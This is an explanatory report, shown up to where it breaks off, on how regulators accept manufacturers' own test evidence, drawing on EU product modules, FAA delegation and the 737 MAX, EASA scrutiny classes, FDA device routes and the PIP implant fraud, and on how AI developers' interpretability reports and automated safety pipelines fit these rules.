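# Acceptance of developer-produced technical evidence in AI conformity assessment

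## Conformity assessment and the maker's own evidence

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product meets its legal requirements. Toasters, pacemakers and airliners all go through some version of it, and nearly always most of the evidence comes from the company that made the product. That company runs the tests, writes up the results and analyses the risks. A regulator or government-designated body then decides how far to rely on this work and on what conditions. These conditions are called acceptance rules. They developed around physical products, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 extended the same way of regulating to AI systems, whose developers can offer kinds of evidence that the older rules were not written for.

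### First, second and third parties

The vocabulary of conformity assessment comes from an international standard, ISO/IEC 17000. The British standards body BSI lists testing, inspection, validation, verification, certification and accreditation among the functions of conformity assessment, and a first, second or third party may perform them. The first party is the product's maker. A second party has a buyer's or user's interest in the product, such as a carmaker that audits its brake supplier's factory. A third party is independent of both maker and buyer.

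When the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2020), revised the standard, it added "impartiality" and "independence" as separate terms. The distinction is useful because a company's own laboratory can never be independent of the company, but the company may be able to organise it so that its engineers judge impartially. EU product law allows this kind of laboratory, called an accredited in-house body. It must be a distinct part of the company, take no part in designing, making or selling what it assesses, and satisfy a national accreditation body that it is competent.

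In the EU, the third party is usually a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess conformity. It may not design, make, supply, buy or use the products it assesses, or offer consultancy that would compromise its judgement. Its assessors' pay may not depend on how many assessments they do or on the results.

### The file and the standards

These rules come from the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), the general framework for EU product law. The Decision contains model clauses and procedures but does not regulate any particular product itself. EU legislators have made a political commitment to use these models when they write product laws, but may depart from them where a sector has different needs. Medical devices are among the examples in the Decision.

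Under the model clauses the maker has to draw up technical documentation, a file that would let somebody else assess the product. It contains an analysis of the risks and, where they apply:

- a general description of the product;
- design and manufacturing drawings, with the explanations a reader needs to follow them;
- a list of the standards the maker applied, and a description of its own solutions where it did not apply them;
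- the results of design calculations and examinations;
- test reports.

In the simplest procedure, the maker keeps this file for ten years after the product goes on the market and shows it to a national authority on request. Nobody outside the company has to read it unless an authority asks for it.

The law for the product determines what the file has to prove. EU laws of this type are deliberately general. They set "essential requirements" for results, such as that an appliance must not give its user an electric shock, and leave the engineering to standards. A harmonised standard is one that a European standardisation body has adopted at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited the standard, a product that follows it has a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. The maker then has to show only that its design matches the standard, rather than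 argue that the design is safe in general.

The presumption has limits. A member state or the Commission can object to a standard that falls short of the law, and an authority can order a product that proves dangerous off the market, even if it complies with every rule. Makers can also ignore the standard and justify their own solution, which is their only option when no standard exists yet, as often happens with new technology. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* puts the average time to develop a standard at six years. The Commission wants to cut this to four and to clarify the use of "common specifications", a fallback for when full standards are not ready.

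### Why regulators start from the maker's evidence

According to a recital in the Decision, the manufacturer is best placed to carry out the whole assessment because it knows the design and production process in detail. This is the main reason the duty to assess stays with the manufacturer alone. Notified bodies intervene where the law for the product requires it, but the manufacturer always signs the final declaration and is responsible for it.

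The European Commission's *Introduction to Conformity Assessment and Conformity Assessment Procedures* (2009) says that manufacturers quite often have very well equipped laboratories, which are sometimes more competent than outside bodies. This applies to new and complex products, where the know-how for testing stays inside the firm that invented them. Sending such a product to an outside laboratory could mean a worse test at a higher price. The document is guidance and cites no data for the claim, but the claim is plausible for a company that has just invented a material nobody else has handled.

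Authorities check few products after they go on sale, a task known as market surveillance. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that in 2024 they checked 102 products per million inhabitants, or roughly 46,000 across the EU. Customs officers checked 82 of every million imports, down from 203 in 2022, because the number of parcels had risen so sharply. In its own annual report, the Commission called market surveillance "insufficient". These figures count checks rather than inspectors and concern goods already on sale, so they are indirect evidence of what authorities could do beforehand. Still, authorities that can check so few products after sale could not generate the test data for every new product before sale.

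The maker still gains from a favourable result, and because it knows the product best, its omissions are hard for anyone else to spot. According to Ashton, EU authorities checked toys and small electronics from four large online marketplaces in the spring of 2025 and found that 55 per cent of the goods broke the rules and, in laboratory tests, that 84 per cent of products were dangerous. The authorities had picked goods that they already suspected, and some of the sellers may never have carried out an assessment, so the figures do not measure how often honest self-assessment goes wrong. They do show that a product being on sale is poor evidence that anyone has tested it properly.

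### From self-declaration to type approval

Legal systems differ in how much they trust manufacturers and how much they check them, and car regulation shows both ends of the range. In the United States, a carmaker certifies that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards and attaches a label saying so. It may not issue the certificate if, with reasonable care, it would have known that the certificate was false. No official approves the model before it goes on sale, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys cars on the open market, tests a selection against the standards and can order a recall.

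In the EU the same car needs type approval. A national authority (in Germany, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt) must approve the model before the first sale, and the carmaker must then show that the cars it produces match the approved type. A testing organisation designated by the authority runs the tests or watches the carmaker run them. For certain tests the authority may designate the carmaker itself. So even at the strict end of the range, much of the evidence comes from the maker, and the two systems differ mainly in whether an official must approve the model before it is sold.

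Other arrangements fall between these ends. Marked beer glasses count as measuring instruments in EU law, and their maker can declare conformity itself as long as either a notified body or the maker's own accredited in-house body tests random samples. For a pacemaker, a notified body reviews the manufacturer's file before the device may be sold. Aviation has its own arrangement, delegation, in which people inside the manufacturer make official findings on the regulator's behalf.

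### The EU's modules

The European Parliament and Council set out these possibilities as a menu of procedures called modules, lettered A to H. Some cover both a product's design and its production. Others cover only one, so legislators have to combine them.

| Module | Phase | What the maker does | What another body does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Design and production | Tests, documents and declares conformity | Nothing |
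| A1, A2 | Design and production | As in A | A notified body or the maker's accredited in-house body tests set aspects of every product (A1) or random samples (A2) |
| B | Design | Submits the file, usually with specimens | A notified body examines the design and certifies the type |
| C | Production, after B | Ensures that products match the certified type | Nothing, though variants C1 and C2 add the checks of A1 and A2 |
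| D, E | Production, after B | Runs a quality system for production (D) or for final inspection and testing only (E) | A notified body assesses the quality system |
| F | Production, after B | Keeps production in line with the type | A notified body tests every product or a statistical sample |
| G | Design and production | Builds, tests and documents each item | A notified body examines and tests each item |
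| H | Design and production | Runs a quality system that covers design as well | A notified body assesses the quality system, and in variant H1 the design too |

Modules D, E and F also have variants (D1, E1, F1) that do not require the type examination in module B. The European Commission recommends these variants for simple products that do not pose a great risk.

The module letters do not indicate how closely the notified body examines the product. Under module G, which suits turbines and other costly one-off products, the notified body tests the actual item the customer will receive. Under module H, it mainly judges whether the company has a sound system for designing and checking its products. Under module B, it may examine a complete specimen, the technical file plus specimens of critical parts, or the file alone. In the last case, a product can pass third-party examination without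 the notified body having handled it. The supporting evidence in the file can include tests from the maker's own laboratory.

The Decision describes the procedures as running "from the least to the most stringent", whereas the Commission's note treats them all as leading to the same level of conformity. Both descriptions are correct, because a toaster under module A and a turbine under module G have the same legal standing once the maker has signed the declaration, though the turbine has had more outside checking.

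Legislators choose among the modules mostly by risk. Under the Decision, they are to consider the type of product and the nature and degree of its risks, and to avoid procedures too burdensome for those risks. Where a third party must be involved, they are to let the maker choose between having its quality system assessed and having its products certified.

Under the EU's Pressure Equipment Directive, a calculation determines which conformity assessment procedures a maker can use. For a vessel that holds a dangerous gas, the maker multiplies the maximum pressure in bar by the volume in litres. A 20-litre vessel at 2 bar comes to 40, which puts it in the lowest category, where module A is enough. The same vessel at 60 bar comes to 1,200, which puts it in the highest category, where the maker must choose one of four options (B with D, B with F, G or H1), all of which involve a notified body.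 The calculation works because pressure times volume is a fair proxy for the energy that a burst would release. Few other products have a hazard that can be estimated with one multiplication, so legislators sort most of them by category and intended use.

The 2008 framework remains in force, but the Commission is preparing a revision called the European Product Act. *Konec jedovatých hraček?*, a report in the Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny, said that the Commission planned to present the act within weeks and that its exact content was still unclear.

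### Five questions for acceptance rules

A regulator that plans to rely on the maker's evidence for any product must answer five questions. The EU framework covers some of them much more fully than others.

1. Who judges the evidence? EU legislation may give the task to the manufacturer, a notified body or a public authority, and the European Parliament and Council set out at length who qualifies as a notified body.
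2. What must the maker hand over? Under module A it hands over nothing until an authority asks. Under module B the notified body gets the whole file, but it may release its own evaluation report only with the maker's agreement, apart from what it owes to the authority that supervises it.
3. How did the maker produce the data, and how has it kept them? Here the framework is thin. The list of what goes in the file includes test reports and the results of calculations, with no separate entry for the raw data behind them.
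4. Are the tools trustworthy? If a notified body supervises tests under module A1, the European Commission holds it responsible for the suitability, calibration and traceability of the equipment, even when that equipment stands in the maker's laboratory. The tools in question are measuring instruments.
5. What can the authority re-test? Under module A2 the assessing body picks the moment and takes its samples on site. Under module B it may ask for more specimens. After sale, market surveillance authorities can evaluate any product that they have reason to think dangerous.

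### Two newer kinds of evidence

The interpretability report is one of two kinds of evidence that an AI developer can put in a conformity file and a maker of pressure vessels cannot. It is the developer's account of what happens inside a model, offered as evidence about the model's behaviour. For example, engineers at a company that sells a model for ranking job applicants might find a small group of internal components that becomes active whenever a CV contains clues to the applicant's age. They switch the group off, run the same CVs again and see older applicants move up the ranking. Their report identifies the components, describes the experiment and concludes that the model penalises older applicants through them. It would probably fall under the results of examinations in the Decision's list of contents.

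The other kind of evidence is a safety analysis from an automated pipeline, which is software, often including AI models, that generates and runs tests, grades the results and drafts the analysis. For example, a company may want to show that its customer-service chatbot will not give dangerous advice about medicines. One AI model writes 20,000 questions and the chatbot answers them. A second model grades the answers, a third turns the grades into a risk analysis, and an employee reads the draft and signs it. The company chose all three models and wrote their instructions. The file then contains a test report and a risk analysis, the same types of document it would contain for an ordinary product such as a toaster.

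## Letting the manufacturer make official findings: aviation

When Boeing seeks US certification for an airliner, its own employees make many of the official decisions about whether the aircraft meets the rules, acting under authority delegated by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA therefore does not need to hire an expert on every part of every aircraft, but an engineer may have to judge colleagues' reports when their employer badly wants the certificate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also relies on manufacturers' evidence, and has an unusually explicit rule for deciding how much of it to check.

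### How a design gets its certificate

To put a new airliner into production, a manufacturer needs a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of the design. Under the U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates*, the FAA may do the necessary tests itself or have the applicant do them. In practice applicants do most of them. The work has four steps:

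1. The FAA and the manufacturer settle the certification basis, the list of regulations that the design has to meet. If the design has a novel feature that the regulations do not cover properly, the FAA adds special conditions for it.
2. For each regulation they agree on a means of compliance, such as a flight test, a laboratory test, a calculation or a comparison with an earlier design.
3. The manufacturer carries out the test or analysis and writes a report.
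4. Somebody with official authority reads the report, perhaps after watching the test, and makes a finding of compliance.

Once all the findings have been made, the FAA issues the type certificate. Each aircraft built then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. Delegation changes who makes the findings, but the manufacturer produces the evidence either way.

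Under the regulation on system failures, the more harm a failure could do, the rarer the manufacturer has to show it to be. A lot can therefore depend on a single judgement of how severe a failure would be. FAA guidance puts the limit for a "catastrophic" failure, one that would probably destroy the aircraft, at about one in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. The limit is about one in ten million for a "hazardous" failure and about one in 100,000 for a "major" one, which noticeably adds to the crew's workload or reduces safety margins.

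To apply these limits, the manufacturer's engineers do a functional hazard assessment. They list the ways each function could fail and assign each failure a severity category. The category determines how much redundancy and analysis the function needs, so if the engineers choose one that is too low, the function will get too little of both, even if they do all the later work perfectly.

### Who makes the finding

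Under the U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates*, the FAA may delegate to a qualified private person the examination, testing and inspection needed for a certificate, as well as the issuing of the certificate. The FAA can withdraw a delegation at any time for any reason, and can reconsider and reverse a delegate's decisions.

The FAA delegates to companies through an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The federal regulations in eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005) distinguish the ODA holder, which is the company, from the ODA unit, a group of two or more people inside the company who do the delegated work. The company must show that it has the staff, facilities and experience for the job. It must also write a procedures manual and get the FAA's approval for it before the unit starts work. The unit may perform only the functions listed in the manual, which can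 include finding that a design complies with the regulations, determining that a part matches its drawings and issuing airworthiness certificates.

The company selects the members under a procedure in the manual, which also sets the knowledge and experience that each position requires. For companies that design aircraft, the U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members* also requires the FAA's approval for anyone selected since 1 January 2022.

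The FAA decides which findings to reserve for itself, and no unit member may issue a certificate until the FAA has made those findings. The FAA may inspect the company's facilities, products and records at any time. The company must keep the data behind each design approval, and the record of why the unit member accepted the data, for as long as the authorization lasts. For airworthiness certificates, it must keep both for two years. An FAA inspector can therefore reconstruct an old finding, which would be much harder with only the test reports and calculation results that the EU's general framework requires.

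Unit members remain company employees, so unlike a notified body's assessors, they depend for their salary and career on a company that has aircraft to deliver. The regulations therefore require the company to give members enough authority and to protect them from conflicting duties and other interference. In 2020 Congress strengthened these protections at makers of large airliners in the U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*. Supervisors at these companies now face civil penalties if they interfere with a member's work.

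The FAA's *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2024) sets rules on interference for all companies with an ODA. Interference includes deliberate pressure and any other duty that conflicts with a member's official work, even if the company did not intend the conflict. It also includes cutting a member's pay for reporting a concern. The company must tell the FAA about an allegation within two business days and investigate it within 30 days. It must also survey all members anonymously each year about unreported interference. Members may contact the FAA directly.

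Because the investigator is an administrator of the company's own unit, a separate FAA team reviews the result before the FAA accepts it. A harder problem is that these protections only help a member who notices the pressure, and an engineer who shares the company's mistaken belief about how pilots behave has nothing to report.

### How EASA decides what to check

EASA instead approves the company's design organisation as a whole, once it is satisfied that the company has a sound system for designing aircraft and verifying its own compliance. The company then declares compliance in its own name, and EASA chooses which parts of the evidence to verify. No company employee makes findings on EASA's behalf, but only the company checks the evidence that EASA chooses not to verify.

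The rule for this choice is 21.B.100, "level of involvement", which dates from 2019. EASA's *Certification specifications* reproduce it with the agency's guidance. The company divides its certification programme into self-contained groups of tests and analyses, and proposes how closely EASA should check each one. EASA then decides based on how likely the group is to contain an unidentified failure to comply, and how much harm that failure could do. Aircraft with AI on board go through the same procedure, because the AI Act leaves them almost entirely to aviation law.

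EASA estimates the likelihood by judging whether anything about the group is novel, whether the group is complex, and how well the company has performed in this field before. It rates the harm as either critical or non-critical. A group is critical if, for example, a failure of the function could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome, or if the design appreciably affects the controls, displays or alerts that the crew uses. The likelihood and harm together determine a risk class from 1 to 4. In the table, the first number is the class for a critical group and the second is the class for a non-critical one.

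| Company's performance | Neither novel nor complex | Novel or complex | Novel and complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 2 |
| Medium | 2 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 4 / 3 |
| Low or unknown | 3 / 2 | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 |

In class 1, EASA verifies nothing. In class 2, it typically reviews a small part of the data and attends few tests or none. In class 3, it reviews a large amount of data and takes part in some tests and audits. In class 4, it also interprets the test results in detail and attends a large number of tests.

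Suppose a manufacturer with a medium record adds a new software function that moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without any action by the pilot. In its memorandum with examples for each technical field, EASA (2024) lists new flight control functions as possible cases of novelty, and automatic trim, which this function performs, as complex. Combined with the medium record, that makes the likelihood high. The function can push the nose down, so a failure could contribute to a catastrophe and the group is critical. High likelihood and a critical group put the function in class 4. For flight controls, this means that EASA witnesses most of the certification tests, reviews the safety assessments and audits the development process at several stages.

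The company might argue that the function is only a variation on one it has used for years. If EASA agrees, the group is complex but no longer novel, and it drops to class 3, where EASA may witness a few selected tests. If EASA also rates the company's record as high, the group drops to class 2, with little or no witnessing. If EASA also accepts that the demonstration is not complex, the group drops to class 1, and EASA verifies nothing about the function, even though it could crash the aircraft.

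The level of scrutiny, from the closest to none, therefore depends on three judgements, and the company makes the first proposal on each. Novelty depends partly on how the company describes its design, unlike the pressure in a vessel, which anyone can read off a gauge.

EASA has some protection against a description chosen for the company's convenience. It can review any compliance data, whatever the class, and must update its involvement when new information appreciably changes the risk. The company must report difficulties that might change the risk to that extent. Changes other than new hardware can also count as novel, such as replacing a test with a simulation or changing the company's assumptions or software tools, though aviation has a separate procedure for qualifying the tools themselves. EASA always treats a demonstration as complex if it puts pilots through a scenario to show how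 crews will cope with a design.

### The 737 MAX

In January 2012 Boeing applied to have the 737 MAX added to the existing 737 type certificate, and the FAA approved the change in March 2017, according to Fortune (2019). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made it handle differently at steep nose-up angles. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a software function that moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. MCAS used one sensor at a time to measure the aircraft's angle to the airflow.

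In the hazard assessment, Boeing's engineers rated an unintended activation of MCAS "major" in normal flight and "hazardous" only in extreme manoeuvres. The ratings depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would feel the nose drop and correct it with the controls, and that if the movement continued they would recognise it as runaway trim, a known fault for which they memorise a procedure. The magazine Flying reported that the same assumption led Boeing to leave MCAS out of pilot training.

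Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as a faulty MCAS would and observing how pilots coped. But it did not simulate the broken sensor that would set MCAS off. On the real aircraft, a false sensor reading also shakes the pilot's control column to warn of a stall and triggers alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots in the simulator therefore had only one symptom to deal with. The crews of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019 had several at once, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

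The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, examined these assumptions in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in the NTSB's announcement that the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed. According to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019), FAA guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions without clear direction on how to allow for several simultaneous alerts. An FAA engineer who followed that guidance could have accepted the same analysis, so moving the finding from Boeing to the FAA would not by itself have corrected the analysis.

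Boeing also had evidence against the certification work's assumption that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds. The House Transportation Committee's final report on the MAX describes a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. One slow response does not show how most pilots would react, but it was a good reason to run more trials with more pilots and to tell the FAA.

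Boeing originally intended MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. If a pilot trimmed the nose back up while a false sensor reading persisted, MCAS would push the nose down again a few seconds later.

Some people at the FAA knew about this. The Department of Transportation's inspector general published a timeline of the certification in 2020. According to Courthouse News, the inspector general found that government staff involved in flight testing knew about the changes to the flight controls, but nobody had told the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft. In a second report in 2021, quoted in The Columbian, the inspector general added that Boeing had mentioned the change in briefings to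 other FAA staff but had played down its significance. Key staff did not properly understand when MCAS activated, or the danger of it activating repeatedly in one flight. FAA engineers did not fully understand the function until after the Lion Air crash.

The FAA's test pilots had the information, but the FAA engineers who needed it did not. I would not attribute this to delegation alone, because the pilots could have told the engineers.

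Even so, delegation made the gap more serious, because an FAA engineer who leaves a safety assessment to the company's unit depends on the company to report when a design change has made that assessment out of date. EASA's rule also depends on the company's reporting, since a company that describes an enlarged function as a small adjustment gives EASA no reason to update its involvement.

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022), the agency worked with Boeing, foreign regulators and independent review panels to identify seven safety issues that had contributed to the accidents. Boeing submitted new software that used both flight control computers at once, and the new design was repeatedly tested for failure conditions.

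### The 2020 reform

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which introduced the rules on interference and on approving unit members. The Act also added a paragraph to the delegation statute in the U.S. Code that bars the FAA from delegating a finding of compliance on a critical feature of an airliner, or the review of a safety assessment for that feature, until the FAA has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human factors, including those about pilots. Routine tasks are exempt.

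A feature is critical if its failure, alone or combined with others, could have catastrophic or hazardous results. This definition would have covered MCAS, since Boeing rated one failure case as hazardous. But a manufacturer that assumes pilots will always cope can rate every failure of a function as "major" or lower. Under those ratings the function is not critical, so nobody has to validate the assumption behind them. The FAA can challenge the ratings, because the test is what a failure could cause and the FAA defines the categories, but its staff have to question a rating before they know that the law requires them to.

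The Act also created an expert panel to review how makers of large airliners use their delegated powers. In February 2024 the panel made 53 recommendations, and the FAA agreed with all of them. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) records that 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The panel found that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit reduced the opportunities for retaliation against members but did not remove them, particularly over pay and furloughs. It makes sense that most of the recommendations were for Boeing, since the unit sits inside the company, but this also means that reforming delegation depends largely on the company that holds the delegated powers.

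The FAA has since replaced fixed audits of these companies with inspections that its staff schedule by risk, under its current order, *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025). According to the FAA's guide to the change (2025), staff rate each delegated function by multiplying severity by likelihood. They judge likelihood from the number of corrective actions the company has not yet completed, and give more weight to systemic problems. This is a sensible way to direct inspectors towards known problems, but it is less useful against an error that nobody has found. Before the first crash, the company would have had no corrective action open for MCAS.

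### Boeing and the FAA on alternating weeks

The FAA had also taken away Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production quality problems. It began to return that authority on 29 September 2025, when Boeing and the FAA started issuing certificates for some aircraft of both models in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). This arrangement allowed a comparison between the two.

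On 17 July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that over the previous eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" whether it or Boeing issued the certificates. Boeing regained the authority to issue them for all MAX and 787 aircraft on 20 July.

Regulators rarely have a comparison like this. The FAA and Boeing's unit worked on the same production lines over the same months, so a gradual improvement in Boeing's factories would have affected both sets of results. If Boeing's unit had been approving aircraft that the FAA would have stopped, it should have made noticeably fewer findings in its weeks.

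The FAA did not publish the number of aircraft or findings, or define "comparable", so it is unclear how much the comparison could reveal. Suppose that each side certified 200 aircraft, and that each aircraft had a one in 200 chance of a serious defect. There would be a 37 per cent chance (0.995 to the power of 200) that none of the 200 aircraft on a given side had such a defect, in which case even an inspector who catches every one would find none. With numbers like these, the comparison could reveal carelessness about common faults but would provide little evidence about rare ones.

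The FAA also reported no randomisation or blinding. Boeing's staff could know in advance whose week it was and that the FAA was comparing the results, so they had a strong reason to be careful. The arrangement also freed inspectors' time, which the FAA used for extra surveillance on the production line. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how the unit will behave after several years of routine.

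Even a perfect version of this experiment would have covered only the last stage of production. An airworthiness inspector checks whether a particular aircraft matches the approved design and is in a safe condition. The flaw in MCAS was part of the approved design, so an aircraft could match that design exactly and still have the flaw. The comparison supports letting Boeing's unit check finished aircraft, but it is not evidence about whether the unit should judge a new flight-control function.

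### Direct review of the MAX-7

The FAA made much the same distinction two weeks later, when it approved the MAX-7, the smallest version of the aircraft, on 3 August 2026. The FAA (2026) stated that it had "performed or directly reviewed" significant work on flight controls, system safety assessments, human factors, crew alerts and other novel, complex or safety-critical areas. The original certification of the MAX went wrong in these areas, and the list resembles EASA's criteria for deciding what to check.

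The FAA also required changes before it approved the design, including updates to the flight-control software and the alerting system. It had Boeing redesign the engine anti-ice system too, because overheating could weaken the structure around the engine inlet. The FAA did not say how much of the work it performed and how much it only reviewed. The difference matters because an official who designs a simulator test can include the other alerts, while one who reads the company's report can ask why they were left out only if the report makes the omission clear.

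The FAA said the review lasted almost a decade, compared with about five years from application to approval for the first MAX. Some of that decade was spent on the redesigns and the aftermath of the crashes, so it is a poor estimate of how long direct review takes. Still, the length suggests why the FAA keeps such review for the riskiest parts of a design and leaves much of the rest to the manufacturer's own staff.

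## Reviewing the manufacturer's file: medical devices

Medical devices are approved by reviewers outside the company that makes them, whereas the FAA lets Boeing's employees approve Boeing's products. The reviewers work for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States and for a notified body in the EU. They spend most of their time reading a file that the maker compiled, and they often never handle the device. A careful reader can spot a missing test or a conclusion that does not follow from the data. But if the maker builds the product from a different material from the one in the file, the file may contain no sign of the change.

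### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most class I devices, such as bandages, go on sale without a review. Makers of other devices generally take one of three routes to market. In all three, the applicant, whom the FDA calls the sponsor, runs or commissions the tests.

The most common route is the 510(k), named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The sponsor must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the data must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

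In a 510(k) file for a new hospital infusion pump, the manufacturer would submit a comparison with an older pump (the predicate), bench tests of how accurately the new pump delivers fluid, electrical safety tests, tests of the plastics that touch the drug, and records of its software checks. Most 510(k) files contain no clinical trial. The new pump only has to match the predicate, which the FDA may have cleared by comparison with an even older pump.

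The De Novo route is for new types of low- to moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. If the FDA grants the request, it usually writes "special controls" for the whole type, such as a particular accuracy test, and later makers can use the device as their predicate. The first sponsor's evidence therefore influences what the FDA asks of that sponsor's competitors.

Class III devices, such as pacemakers and breast implants, generally need premarket approval (PMA). The sponsor must show reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective, nearly always with clinical trials. It must report every relevant investigation it knows of or reasonably should know of, including unfavourable ones. It must also describe how it makes the device, and supply samples if the FDA reasonably requires them.

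| Route | Typical device | Evidence from the sponsor | FDA inspection before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Infusion pump | Comparison with a predicate, bench tests, sometimes clinical data | Rare |
| De Novo | First device of a new, moderate-risk type | Bench tests, often clinical data | Possible |
| PMA | Pacemaker | Bench tests, clinical trials, manufacturing details | Usual |

### Declarations in place of test reports

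A sponsor can leave some test reports out of the file by declaring that its device conforms to a standard that the FDA recognises. According to FDA training slides, the sponsor attests that the device meets all the standard's requirements and that all testing is complete. The tests must have used the finished device, not a prototype.

The FDA's current final guidance is *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018), which replaced three older guidances. Like all FDA guidance, it is not binding. A sponsor may use a standard without declaring conformity to it, but must then submit the underlying data.

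A declaration can replace the full test report when the standard sets both the test method and the pass mark, because the FDA then knows what result the device must have achieved. If the standard sets only the method, the FDA still needs the results. For example, a standard might specify how to measure wear in an artificial hip but not how much wear is acceptable.

By law, the FDA must accept a declaration unless the supporting data do not show conformity or the standard does not apply to the device. It can ask for those data at any time. The sponsor must keep them for two years after the FDA's decision or for the expected life of the device, whichever is longer, and falsifying a declaration is an offence. These safeguards are sensible, but a reviewer who has only the declaration has little reason to suspect a weak test and ask for the data.

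The FDA's Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA) adds a check on the laboratory. The FDA recognises accreditation bodies, which assess a laboratory's competence against the international standard for testing laboratories and the FDA's own specifications. The FDA then grants the laboratory ASCA accreditation. According to RegDesk, a regulatory information service, the accreditation covers only particular standards and test methods. These mainly concern electrical safety and whether materials are compatible with the body.

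The sponsor hires the laboratory and submits its declaration with a summary test report. The FDA's *Manufacturers* page says the scheme is designed to reduce supporting documents "significantly". The FDA's *Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA)* says the agency charges laboratories nothing to take part and does not discuss a submission's test reports with a laboratory without consulting the sponsor.

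ASCA protects well against incompetence, because an assessor can inspect a laboratory's equipment, staff and procedures. It protects less well against dishonesty, because the sponsor still pays for the test and a well-equipped laboratory can invent a result. The FDA has caught some laboratories doing this.

The scheme began as a pilot under guidance from September 2020, and the FDA made it permanent on 19 September 2023. The FDA's draft guidance *The Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA) Program* (2024) would replace the pilot guidance once final.

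### Requests for data and inspections

An FDA reviewer who finds a gap in a 510(k) file can request additional information from the sponsor. The review stops until the sponsor replies, and the FDA treats the application as withdrawn if the sponsor does not reply within 180 days. Because the infusion pump report has to give the test conditions, a reviewer might notice that the sponsor tested accuracy only at room temperature or only with a full battery.

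The reviewer is much less likely to notice that the sponsor ran the test five times, failed four times and reported only the fifth. Every 510(k) sponsor must sign a statement that it believes its data to be truthful and that it has left out no material fact. The statement makes it easier to punish a sponsor that conceals the four failures, but it does not help the reviewer find them.

An inspector has a better chance of finding problems in the file because she can compare it with other records. Before granting premarket approval, the FDA usually inspects the factory. It can also send inspectors to the hospitals that ran the clinical trial, where they compare the submitted data with patients' records.

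The FDA normally decides on a 510(k) without inspecting the factory. By law, it cannot refuse clearance because of a factory's poor quality system unless the failings are likely to create a serious risk to health. Inspectors may visit later, on a schedule based on risk. Under the quality rules in force since February 2026, they can read a company's internal audit reports and its audits of suppliers, which the previous rules shielded from routine inspection. These documents are useful because employees wrote them to find problems rather than to win approval, though employees may write less candidly now that inspectors can read them.

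### Annex IX: the quality system and the file

The EU divides medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers of most class I devices declare conformity themselves, and makers of all other devices need a notified body. There were 51 designated notified bodies in October 2025, according to MedTech Dive. Their most widely used procedure combines an audit of the company with a review of the product's file. It is set out in Annex IX of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021.

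In the audit, the notified body visits the manufacturer, and its suppliers if appropriate, to check the quality system. The system covers how the manufacturer controls its designs, buys materials, and makes and tests its devices. For instance, the manufacturer must be able to trace the calibration of its test equipment. At least one auditor must have assessed the technology before.

In the file review, the notified body examines the technical documentation, which for a medical device includes clinical evidence. It reviews the file of every class III device and of most class IIb implants. For other class IIa and IIb devices, it reviews representative examples. The notified body can demand further tests or evidence. It must also carry out adequate physical or laboratory tests or ask the manufacturer to do so, so, as under module B, it might never test a device itself.

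After issuing a certificate, the notified body must audit the manufacturer at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The rule, as quoted by the German consultancy Johner Institute, requires the notified body to plan the unannounced visits without disclosing the plan to the manufacturer, and to test a sample of the devices. EU lawmakers adopted these requirements after one manufacturer had deceived its notified body for years.

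### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants around the world. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified its quality system under the directive that preceded the Regulation. PIP's file described implants filled with medical-grade silicone gel. From the early 2000s, PIP filled many of them with a cheaper industrial silicone instead and did not tell TÜV.

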